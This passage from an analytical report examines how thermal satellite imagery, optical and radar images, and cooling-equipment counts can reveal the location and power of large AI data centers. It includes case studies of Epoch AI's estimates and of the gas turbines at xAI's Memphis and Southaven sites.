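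Releasing cooling water at depth, or drawing it from depth, can also help hide the heat. Thermal sensors measure the temperature of roughly the top tenth of a millimetre of the water. A warm jet released near the seabed mixes with cold water as it rises, and it may never reach the surface in summer, when a warm layer lies on top. In the tropics, an operator could draw in deep water 10 K colder than the surface, warm it by 10 K and discharge it at the surface at the same temperature as the surrounding water.

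### The Multispectral Thermal Imager

The US Department of Energy built the Multispectral Thermal Imager, a satellite launched in 2000, partly to find out how much thermal images can reveal about a power plant's cooling system. Its thermal pixels were 20 metres wide, so 25 of them covered the same area as one of Landsat's. *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* (Garrett) describes how the Savannah River National Laboratory tested the satellite on five US nuclear plants, with their operators' permission. Pilgrim discharged warm water into the ocean, Comanche Peak and H. B. Robinson into cooling lakes, and Turkey Point into a network of canals, while Vogtle used cooling towers. Over about two years, the satellite took between 10 and 33 clear images of each plant, while the laboratory's staff measured water temperatures and weather on the ground.

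The team interpreted the images with hydrodynamic models, which calculate currents and temperatures in three dimensions from the discharge, wind and weather. In one image of Pilgrim, the plume ran straight out to sea. In another, it drifted along the shore past the plant's own water intake. The models could simulate both, and Garrett proposed using them to fill the long gaps between images. But the team knew the outlet's location and had measurements from the water, and a foreign government would have neither for a hidden site.

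Even with small pixels, the absolute temperatures were inaccurate. Pendergast and Kurzeja, in *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth*, compared 16 images of Pilgrim with buoy readings. The root-mean-square error was about 3.5 °C at four buoys in open water, and 2.8 °C when they averaged the readings from three of them. Some of this error arose because the buoys measured the water 30 centimetres below the surface. According to the correction they used for sunlit water, the surface is 3.4 °C warmer than the water at that depth in a wind of 1 metre per second, but only 0.1 °C warmer at 5 metres per second. A sheltered patch of sea can therefore look like a discharge on a calm, sunny day.

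### Plumes at coastal power stations

Landsat did better in an early test in California. *Application of Landsat Thematic Mapper data for coastal thermal plume analysis* reports that satellite temperatures around the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on 18 June 1986 were within about 0.6 °C of measurements in the water. The test covered only one day, and the atmospheric correction used data from a local weather balloon.

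The most detailed British evidence is in Faulkner's *Characterisation of industrial thermal plumes discharged into coastal waters using remote sensing* (2020). She used Landsat 8 and ASTER images of seven coastal power stations and counted water as part of a plume if it was at least 1.5 °C warmer than a five-kilometre square of open sea nearby. She considered the satellite measurements too uncertain for the 0.5 °C threshold suggested by earlier work. In a sample of ten scenes, the plume was on average 2.1–6.6 °C warmer than the open water.

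At Sizewell, on the open North Sea coast, the plume on the outgoing tide was 3.5–7 kilometres long and at most about 2 kilometres wide when currents were weak. At Heysham, the plume usually stretched up to 5 kilometres out of the bay on the outgoing tide and stayed close to the shore on the incoming tide. The other five sites varied widely.

| Station | Images | Average reach, falling / rising tide | Longest reach |
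|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley | 40 | 2.5 / 3 km | 9 km |
| Torness | 49 | 1.5 / 1 km | 3.2 km |
| Dungeness | 52 | 3 / 3.5 km | 9 km |
| Hunterston | 43 | 1.7 / 2 km | 5.5 km |
| Hartlepool | 41 | 1 / 1.2 km | 2 km |

These results show that Landsat can monitor a known outlet of this size. They are weak evidence that it can find an unknown one, because Faulkner's method takes the warm patch nearest the power station as the plume and discards the rest. It also excludes a strip of water along the shore, where the sun warms the shallows. Without a known location, each discarded patch could be a false alarm, and Faulkner had no reason to count them.

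At a plant in Fujian, China, Jiang and Wang (2025, *Analysis on temperature field in the coastal area*) found that water near the outlet was up to 3.0 °C warmer than its surroundings once the reactors were running. But before the reactors started, temperatures within 2 kilometres already differed by up to 2.5 °C, and the water at the future outlet was 1.0–1.5 °C warmer than at the intake. An analyst with a single image could easily have mistaken this natural pattern for a discharge.

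Comparing images from before and after start-up largely solves this. In *Quantifying Thermal Discharges from Nuclear Power Plants*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 139 good Landsat scenes of China's Haiyang plant from 2013 to 2024, about one a month. Before the plant opened in 2018, the monthly average temperatures at the outlet and intake differed by no more than about 0.5 °C. Afterwards, the outlet was 4.6 °C warmer than the intake in September and 7.3 °C warmer in January. The area warmed by at least 1 °C at some point covered 33 square kilometres in summer and 19 in winter, when stronger vertical mixing dilutes the plume sooner.

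Other Chinese sites fall in the same range. Two power plants on Yueqing Bay warmed about 18 square kilometres of water by at most 4.5 °C, according to *Detection of thermal pollution from power plants*. *Monitoring of thermal plume discharged from thermal and nuclear power plants* (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2016) found that the warming depended on the plants' capacity, the coastline and the tide, and that only a small area warmed by more than 3 °C.

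### Can a plume reveal the plant's power?

Calculating a plant's output from its warm discharge is easy in principle. Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory explains the method on *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, a website about the satellite. An analyst can calculate the output from the flow and temperature of the discharge before it mixes. After mixing, the analyst has to add up the extra heat in the warm surface layer, whose thickness depends on the wind. A satellite doesn't measure the flow or the layer's thickness.

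Haiyang gives a rough idea of the error. The plant's two reactors generate 2.5 GW and reject 4–5 GW of heat, which should produce 100–125 km² K of warming by the surface formula. Wang and colleagues give the average warming in three zones that together cover 40 km². Multiplying each zone's area by its warming and summing gives only about 43 km² K, from which an analyst would estimate 1.7 GW of heat, roughly 40% of the true figure. The rest of the heat is presumably in water outside the zones, or warms the water too little to distinguish it from the reference area.

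The estimate would still have some error if the flow were known. The plant is designed to warm its cooling water by 10.8 °C in winter and 8.1 °C in summer, but the satellite showed average differences of 6.8 °C and 4.9 °C. A small calibration error also matters when the plume is large, since an error of 0.5 °C in the contrast across 40 square kilometres changes the estimate by 0.8 GW.

Lin, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative estimation of sea surface temperature increases resulting from the thermal discharge*, used daily MODIS data from 2002 to 2017 and found a good correlation between the capacity of Chinese coastal plants and the warming of the sea near them. Estimates of a single plant's power from such a correlation can still be poor, and on an open coast an error of a factor of two or more seems likely. It is much easier to tell whether a plant is running, and analysts have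 used the river plume at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor to do this.

Cooling ponds are more promising because the heat cannot drift away. Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues report in *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery* that Comanche Peak puts about 4.5 GW of heat into a lake of 13.3 square kilometres. By the surface formula, this would keep the lake about 8 K warmer on average than it would otherwise be. The group also tried to measure the heat loss directly. As water loses heat, small convection cells form at its surface, and the temperature differences between them grow with the heat loss. Across more than a thousand images from two lakes, the correlation between these differences and the heat loss was 0.84 after a correction for wind. But the camera was on a six-metre mast on a boat, and satellite pixels would probably blur most of the cells together.

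In cold climates, ice cover is a cruder but more practical measure of waste heat. *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, by Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio, describes a Michigan plant that puts 200–500 MW of heat into a pond of 3.7 square kilometres. Their model gave an average winter ice cover of 96% with no heat, 75% with half the actual heat, 56% with all of it and 20% with double. Ice cover falls almost linearly with heat, so an analyst could estimate a plant's power from the ice visible in ordinary photographs. Only the winter average is useful, because the measured cover went from about 5% to 91% in eight days. Two ways of modelling radiation from the sky gave average ice covers of 64% and 70% on the days with measurements, a difference equivalent to changing the plant's heat by about 15%.

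None of these methods can tell a water-cooled cluster from a power station that releases as much heat.

### Floating and underwater sites

The underwater data center off Shanghai is visible from orbit by its transformer platform, which Covert Shores identified in satellite images in the middle of a wind farm. The servers are in a steel structure on the seabed, at a depth of only 10 metres, according to *Deep Sea, Hot Data* (Yu, 2026). Covert Shores puts the capacity so far at 2.3 MW, whereas Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* describes a 24 MW facility in full operation. Even 24 MW would produce at most 0.6 km² K of surface warming, which Landsat probably would not detect in tidal water.

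*AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) reports that, according to the Hainan site's engineering contractor, the sea nearby has warmed by less than 1 °C. A data center on land at Sines in Portugal returns its seawater about 1 °C warmer. Both figures are below Faulkner's detection threshold even before any further mixing.

A large hidden site could dilute its heat in the same way. To remove 2 GW while warming the water by only 1 K, it would need 480 cubic metres of water a second, ten times the flow of an ordinary plant. Pumping that water against the equivalent of a 5-metre rise would use about 35 MW, a modest amount for a 1 GW cluster. However, the intakes and outlets would be enormous, and losing the heat through the surface would still require 50 km² K of warming (area multiplied by temperature rise), unless currents carried the heat away.

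Such a site would be easier to detect if it stayed in one place. Natural warm patches move with the weather and the currents, so averaging hundreds of images weakens them while a fixed source remains. Averaging could therefore make a difference of less than 1 °C detectable, even with the 1-kilometre pixels of the sensors that cover the open ocean every day. Rodgers found such pixels too coarse to show plumes, but they did show the faint background heat at the larger British sites. Averaging would not work for a ship that moved every few weeks.

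Floating power plants would make a good test. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, moored at Pevek in the Arctic, has two reactors that together produce 300 MW of heat and up to 70 MW of electricity. At full electrical output it must release about 230 MW of heat, enough to keep nearly 6 km² of the water's surface 1 K warmer. In winter, open water in the surrounding ice might be easier to see than the warmth itself. The largest power ships generate about 470 MW of electricity, but their oil- or gas-burning engines lose much of their heat through the exhaust, so their warm-water plumes should be similar in size. These vessels' positions are public, so analysts could compare images from before and after each one arrived.

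## Turbines, reactors and cooling equipment in satellite images

Warm water can reveal that a site gives off gigawatts of heat, but an analyst has to see the machinery to work out what the site is. Most images used for this are ordinary colour photographs, which need daylight and a clear sky and show only the outsides of buildings. Their advantage is sharpness, as the best commercial cameras have pixels 30 centimetres wide, about a twelfth the width of HotSat's.

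### What each part looks like from above

An object generally has to be several pixels wide to be recognisable. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land, new roofs and large tanks. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is smaller than one of those pixels, but is 18 pixels wide at 30-centimetre resolution. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are usually less than a metre across, so they span about three pixels at 30 centimetres and fewer than two at 50. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives limits of 50 centimetres for most parts of a data center and better than 30 for the fans on chillers, which is consistent with these calculations.

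The resolutions in the table for data halls, fuel supplies and reactors are rough estimates from the size of each object.

| Part | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data halls | Very large, flat, pale roofs | 10 m to notice, 50 cm to examine | Warehouses, which have trucks and loading bays along their sides |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows of identical machines, each with a round exhaust stack and a square grey housing for the air filters | 50 cm | A power station that serves the grid |
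| Backup generators | Long rows of thin, pale boxes without fans, close to the halls | 50 cm | Shipping containers, batteries |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few large, round fan openings | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans, on the roof or beside the hall | Better than 30 cm to count fans | Ordinary ventilation units |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers, metal frames and thin shadows | 50 cm | A neighbour's substation |
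| Fuel tanks | Circles, often 20–90 m across | 10 m | Oil depots, water tanks |
| Buried gas pipeline | Straight cleared strip that ends at a small metering station | 3–10 m | Water pipelines, tracks |
| Large reactor | Round or domed building beside a long turbine hall | 1–3 m | Few, except for small reactors in plain buildings |

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. None of these is enough on its own. The equipment also varies between countries. In China, substations are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it, and in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors too. The Federation of American Scientists adds that equipment next to a data hall may belong to someone else.

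Fuel supplies are harder to conceal than the table indicates, because a gigawatt plant burns so much fuel. At 38% efficiency, simple-cycle turbines need about 4,500 tonnes of natural gas a day, or 10,000 cubic metres in liquefied form. A large gas carrier holds about 174,000 cubic metres, so an offshore cluster would empty one every 17 days. A plant running on diesel would burn about 6,200 cubic metres a day, and a tank 60 metres across and 15 metres high would hold a week's supply. A pipeline avoids tanker traffic but leaves a scar, which crops may cover within a few seasons but which can remain visible in a desert for decades.

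A reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, so it has no tank farm or regular deliveries. Its cooling works are easier to see. An inland plant may have concrete cooling towers more than 100 metres wide at the base, visible even in Sentinel-2 images, while a coastal plant has a pump house, an intake and an outfall. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to identify the main parts of China's CFR-600 reactor. Small reactors, some partly below ground, could be much less distinctive, but a gigawatt of them would need cooling works about as large as those of a single large reactor with the same output.

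### Checking a company's announcements at Ajman

The Federation's best evidence is of progress at a site whose location was already public. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement confirms this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

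On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows bare ground where the eastern part of the building would stand, with no finished foundation. Images from late May and June show concrete still being poured, and the steelwork appears close to completion only in late August. The Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but no ordinary reading of the phrase fits the images. Khazna had also first promised that the center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving a more plausible date of December 2026 for the initial phase.

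A few free images were enough to catch a misleading claim about a known site, but they would have been much less useful for discovering it. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced yards and some white storage units near a housing development, with nothing to suggest a data center. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that such images are suitable for tracking construction but not for finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic.

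Construction is also the only time satellite images can show the inside of the building, because the roof is not yet on. The foundations may show where the rows of server racks will stand, and an analyst could use this to estimate the eventual capacity. An analyst who finds a site after it is finished can still check old images. Sentinel-2 has photographed most land every few days since 2017, but its pixels are too coarse to show rack positions. Archives of sharper images have gaps wherever no customer asked for a picture.

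### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The size of the cooling system limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a data center's power. An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor area of the unit. Epoch AI has fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with separate versions for chillers and cooling towers, and these convert the measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. Two formulas then give the power:

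IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE compares capacities instead of yearly averages. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. The cooling overhead, a value between 1 and the peak PUE, accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

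One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document allows a check, because it states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

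144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the IT power would be 210.5 / 1.1 ≈ 191 MW, and the total facility power would be 191 × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, well under half of what the towers could support. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for the hottest days. The standard conversion also assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) on each pass, and a smaller drop would mean less heat. The permit confirms that the model can estimate the size of a cooling tower from above, but the computers may draw far less power than the towers could support.

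The model's overall record is better than this example suggests. Epoch AI expects 80% of the model's estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or between about 0.7 and 1.4 GW for a 1 GW site. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as estimates based on the number of chips, where Epoch AI had them. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on these values, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the range for xAI's first Memphis site was 200–500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

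Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook rows of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, so the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat for a given fan size because no water evaporates in them. The analysts noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size.

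At an off-grid site with a steam plant, the plant's cooling towers or condensers may look the same from above as those for the data halls. At a 1 GW cluster with its own reactor, the cooling equipment removes 3 GW of heat in total, so an analyst who attributed all of it to computers would overestimate the cluster's power threefold.

Much of Epoch AI's accuracy also depends on evidence that a secretive state would not provide. The close-up of the Omaha towers came from Vexcel, which photographs from aircraft and produces sharper images than any commercial satellite. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared power figures from six sources, including company statements. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

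Overhead images can't show which chips a site uses, so Epoch AI usually infers them from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. Purchase records for a hidden cluster would presumably be hidden too, and a wrong guess could badly distort the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 32,000 H100-equivalents from 169 MW of IT power at a Chinese site with Nvidia's H20 chips. Epoch AI's *Google Arcola* estimates 108,000 from 77 MW at a site in Virginia, which is more than seven times as much computing per megawatt.

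### Designs with little or no visible cooling

In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI wrote that the "massive chillers" of large data centers were hard to hide. This is true of most current designs, but standard Amazon Web Services buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects their design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack.

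Water-cooled chillers are another partial exception, because they usually stand indoors. Their cooling towers are still visible outside, unless the site releases its heat into a river or the sea. In that case, images of a cluster on the coast might show only plain roofs and a pump house, and images of one on a ship might show only openings in the hull. The main evidence of cooling would then be the warm-water plume, which has the weaknesses already described. With fewer fans visible, analysts would also lose the easiest way to tell whether the site was running.

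### Signs that a site is running

A complete set of equipment shows what a site could do. Analysts look for movement, vapour and heat to find out whether any of the equipment is switched on.

High-resolution satellites usually record different colours a fraction of a second apart. When software combines the colours, stationary objects line up, but anything that has moved leaves coloured fringes. The blade tips of a fan 5.5 metres across that turns twice a second move at about 35 metres per second, or 3.5 metres in a tenth of a second. A running fan can therefore appear as a patch of false colour in a single image.

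Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cited the many fans with these artefacts, together with cars parked at the entrances, as "strong evidence" that two buildings in Utah were operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* continued to list the capacity of a Meta site in Huntsville as zero, because only a few fans showed the effect and construction was still under way. Engineers test fans before the servers arrive, so running fans can make a building look operational too early. Fan activity can also lead analysts to underestimate computing activity, since an operator may switch off some fans in cool weather while the chips run at full load.

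A December 2025 image of Zhangbei shows snow in the fan openings of some newly installed chillers. Epoch AI concluded that these chillers were off, because warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow.

The cars at Eagle Mountain are weak evidence by themselves of whether the site is operating. The Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles only show that staff are probably on site. Construction can also continue after the computers start, as it did at xAI's Memphis data center. A finished data center needs few people, so a nearly empty car park would not mean that it was idle.

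Visible vapour is much stronger evidence, at least when it comes from a wet cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats steam as clear evidence that two buildings were running. Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus Data Center Secrets Exposed* reports that a cloud from the cooling towers of another Google site in Ohio was visible for miles on a day well below freezing.

The same output can produce no visible plume in warm or dry air. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) describes software that uses satellite images to estimate whether power stations are running and how hard. For plumes from chimneys with wet scrubbers, the researchers discarded every image taken at 32 °C or above, at 24 °C or above if the relative humidity was 36% or less, and at 14 °C or above if it was 26% or less. These rules come mainly from coal plants, and cooling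 towers have somewhat different limits. The large concrete towers at power stations produce bigger plumes that stay visible in warmer weather. The limits for the smaller, fan-driven towers at data centers are probably between those for chimneys and large towers, so a cluster in a hot desert might show no vapour for months.

Plume size is a poor measure of output even in good conditions. In tests on plants outside the training data, the best single-image model in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* had a typical error of about a fifth of a plant's capacity. The satellites also passed in mid-morning, so the method provides little information about output at night. This matters less for a training cluster, which would run more steadily than most power stations. Gas turbines without steam equipment are even harder to assess from plumes, because their clean,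 hot exhaust is normally invisible in a photograph.

When none of these signs is visible, a start date may be little more than a guess based on the state of construction. Epoch AI assumes by default that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished.

Drone flights have shown how wrong such guesses can be. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that a 50 MW hall in Vineland, New Jersey, had all its rooftop cooling in place on 9 March 2026, but a thermal survey found that the hall was not running, five months after its reported start date. Epoch AI later inferred from an April satellite image that the hall had begun operating in early 2026 with about 50 MW of IT capacity, according to Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's dataset. SynMax's *Generators Running* reports that on 25 June a drone found hot exhaust on 25 of the site's 62 generators and only parts of the rooftop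 cooling warm. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but its observations are specific and the June flight supports the March one. Epoch AI probably put the start date too early or the capacity at that date too high.

The same dataset has a second case, at Lake Mariner in New York State. Epoch AI counted a building there as operational from the end of March 2026, after the developer said that half was running and the rest would follow that month. But a drone video on 8 May showed no fan movement. Fans that are still at one moment in spring do not prove that the building was idle, but the satellite images alone had given no reason to doubt that it was running. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* uses drone images of spinning fans to confirm that a building was running, but a foreign government could not count on flying a drone over a secret site.

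### Radar under cloud and at night

Cloud and darkness limit synthetic aperture radar much less than an ordinary camera. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes, so it doesn't need sunlight, and wavelengths of a few centimetres pass through cloud.

A small antenna on its own would give a hopelessly blurred picture. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a 3-metre antenna 600 kilometres away has a beam about 6 kilometres wide at the ground. The satellite gets round this by combining echoes from many points along its orbit, as though they came from one enormous antenna. To reach a resolution δ along the flight path, this artificial antenna needs a length of

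L = λR / 2δ

where λ is the wavelength and R the distance to the target. For half-metre resolution, L is 18 kilometres, which the satellite covers in about two and a half seconds.

The best commercial radar satellites now have resolutions of 25–50 centimetres in their sharpest modes, but these images are only a few kilometres across. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites routinely survey land at a resolution of about 20 metres, and their images are free. The commercial satellites could show rows of turbines and chillers at a suspected site during a cloudy season, while Sentinel-1 could show that a large building or tank had appeared there.

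In radar images, metal edges and corners look bright because they send back strong echoes, while calm water and smooth paving look dark because they reflect the pulses away from the satellite. A ship or platform stands out on a quiet sea, but an industrial site on land produces many bright points that are hard to tell apart. Tall stacks appear to lean towards the satellite and can hide the equipment beside them. Analysts can also compare two radar images taken from nearly the same orbit to find where someone has dug up ground or moved machinery, since both change the pattern of echoes. This could reveal work at a site even during weeks of cloud.

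Radar does not record colour or temperature, so a chiller is harder to tell from a generator in a radar image than in a photograph, and the image does not show how much heat either gives off. Little evidence has been published on using radar to study data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists lists radar as a subject for further research.

### A data center without a power line

At an off-grid site, the substation is the least reliable of Epoch AI's three distinguishing features. Epoch AI looks for one because a data center that starts on its own power will "almost always" connect to the grid at some point. Its analysts also use substations to estimate when a site opened. At Zhangbei, a substation visibly connected to transmission lines was part of their evidence that three buildings were running. According to Globaia's copy of the data, they dated the start of operation at a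 Microsoft site in San Antonio to July 2024, later than the building was ready, because the substation had been incomplete.

An analyst who takes a missing grid connection as a sign that a site is unfinished could dismiss a working cluster that generates its own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that a planned 2 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on an on-site gas microgrid, so a missing line to the public grid there would not indicate a delay. The cable could also be underground or under the sea. The next step is to search the surrounding few kilometres for turbines, a pipeline, tanks or a reactor.

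An off-grid cluster would probably still have transformers and switchgear. Large generators typically produce power at around 20 kilovolts. Carrying 1 GW takes about 29,000 amperes at that voltage but only about 1,700 at 345 kilovolts, so a central power plant would normally raise the voltage before sending electricity across the site. The equipment for this looks much like a grid substation. A site with hundreds of small gas engines beside the halls could omit most of it, and might also have few separate backup generators, since spare engines can do the same job.

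The absence of a transmission line is most informative when the analyst has already found the power plant. Few owners build a gigawatt plant without a customer, so if no line leaves the site, the customer is probably there too. The fairly short list of likely customers includes aluminium smelters, gas-export terminals, large mines and data centers. The first three move huge quantities of material and need ore stores, storage tanks, jetties or heavy traffic. A data center takes in fuel and occasional deliveries of equipment, and ships out nothing visible in images. Long halls with large cooling equipment, their own power plant and no sign of a product would be good grounds for suspecting a data center, though a bitcoin mine would fit the same description.

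## What images of xAI's gas turbines revealed

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has powered two large training clusters in Memphis, Tennessee, with its own gas turbines. For two years residents, lawyers, journalists and regulators have argued about how many turbines it has and how many are running. They have used images from satellites, aircraft and drones, and permits, emails and a securities filing have since supplied some of the answers, so the dispute is the best public test of checking self-generated power from above.

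### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI began installing turbines at its first site, Colossus 1, soon after the announcement of the project in June 2024. Residents noticed them first, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers later took xAI to court. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

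The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) arranged a flight over xAI's site, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists dates one photograph to 31 March 2025. SELC's timeline gives 9 April, which may be when it released the photographs. The Federation says anyone could have bought satellite images and counted the turbines. This is almost certainly right, since the best commercial images are sharp enough to show individual turbines.

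The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 of the 35 were running. An ordinary photograph could not show how many were, because a gas turbine's exhaust is normally invisible. On 24 April SELC had the site photographed from the air again with a thermal camera, and 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

No commercial satellite could have done the same. SatVu had no working satellite at the time, and Landsat's pixels would have blended neighbouring turbines. If each stack opening were 5 square metres, four running turbines in one pixel would have raised its reading by about 2.4 K, roughly as much as a small car park in the sun.

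In early May the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, said that the turbines would soon be removed. On 13 May the campaign group Oil Field Witness filmed large plumes above the site with an optical gas-imaging camera, which records a narrow infrared band that methane absorbs. DeSmog reports that the plumes contained large volumes of unburned methane, but hot exhaust can also show up in that band. The film is therefore better evidence that turbines were still running than that the plumes contained methane, and it does not show how many turbines were on.

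A flight on 15 June found at least 26 turbines, three of them new, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The number of turbines had fallen by a quarter, but total capacity had fallen only from 421 to 407 MW because xAI had replaced small turbines with larger ones. *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), from the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation that SELC represents, credits satellite images with revealing the swap. With either aerial or satellite images, the analyst had to identify the turbine models as well as count them, because the count alone would have been misleading about capacity.

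xAI removed its unpermitted turbines after SELC threatened to sue, and on 2 July the county approved the permit for 15. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October and concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* gives the same number for May 2026.

The conclusion is sound for that one site, but the surplus turbines left Memphis at about the time similar ones began appearing just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to an SELC attorney cited in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

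### From seven turbines to 69 in Southaven

In July 2025 an affiliate of xAI bought a former power plant site in Southaven, which now supplies power to the second cluster, Colossus 2. Satellite analysts saw turbines there in images from September, before neighbours complained about the noise in November. SELC describes those complaints as the first public sign that turbines were operating at the site.

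SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, and Epoch AI disagreed about what the images meant. SemiAnalysis described seven 35 MW turbines as operating. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says several turbines were not fully connected on 8 September but looked connected by 19 October.

In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines for Colossus 2. None had an air permit, because Mississippi exempted turbines on trailers for up to a year. Late that month Evan Simon, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, used a thermal drone to find out how many were on. Fences and trees hide most of the site from the ground, so he launched the drone from a resident's back garden across the street. The hot stacks looked like "giant burning candles", he said in *Inside the reporting*. He consulted three experts before reporting that at least 15 turbines were running.

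Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* adds that, according to public records, xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since November. A single thermal survey gives only a minimum count of the turbines in use, because turbines that are cold during the survey may run at other times.

Commercial satellites could not have replaced the drone either, since HotSat-2 was not yet in orbit. Its pixels may be small enough to distinguish neighboring hot stacks. Southaven would be a good place to test this, because analysts could compare the images with the state's records.

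xAI had acknowledged 27 turbines. Mississippi's regulators then counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Scientific American. But the regulators seem to have relied at least partly on what the company told them. The increase from 27 to 46 matches the 19 extra turbines that WIRED found in emails between a state official and a consultant, as summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*.

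Satellite images may have shown turbines before state records did. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in images from mid-May, when the state's figure was 46. In June the NAACP and its allies put the number at 57 or more and said 11 had arrived since mid-May. They also accused xAI of late and inconsistent disclosures to the state (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*).

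If Cleanview's count was right, most of those 11 were already on the site in mid-May. Late reporting seems more likely than Cleanview mistaking other equipment for turbines, because the state's count reached 60 within weeks.

At the end of July, xAI agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The newest can stay until July 2027. The company is also building a permanent plant with 41 turbines, and in November the state's permit board upheld its permit (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

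An analyst checking this agreement from overhead images will have to count the turbines and also tell the temporary ones from the permanent ones by their mountings and positions, because Cleanview lists the same model, the Titan 130, in both fleets.

The table shows how each observation was made and whether a commercial satellite could have made it at the time.

| Date | Finding | Platform | Possible by commercial satellite then? |
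|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 35 turbines in Memphis | Aircraft | Yes |
| April 2025 | 33 of the 35 giving off heat | Aircraft with thermal camera | No |
| May 2025 | Plumes above the Memphis site | Gas-imaging camera near the site | No, not at this level of detail |
| June 2025 | At least 26 turbines in Memphis, 407 MW | Aircraft | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several turbines in Southaven | Satellite | Yes |
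| October 2025 | 12 turbines in Memphis | Satellite | Yes |
| January 2026 | At least 15 of 27 running in Southaven | Thermal drone | No |
| May 2026 | 59 turbines in Southaven | Satellite | Yes |
| July 2026 | 69 temporary turbines in Southaven | State regulators, at least partly from company reports | Yes for the count; HotSat-2 might have shown which were hot |

### Was Colossus 2 really a gigawatt?

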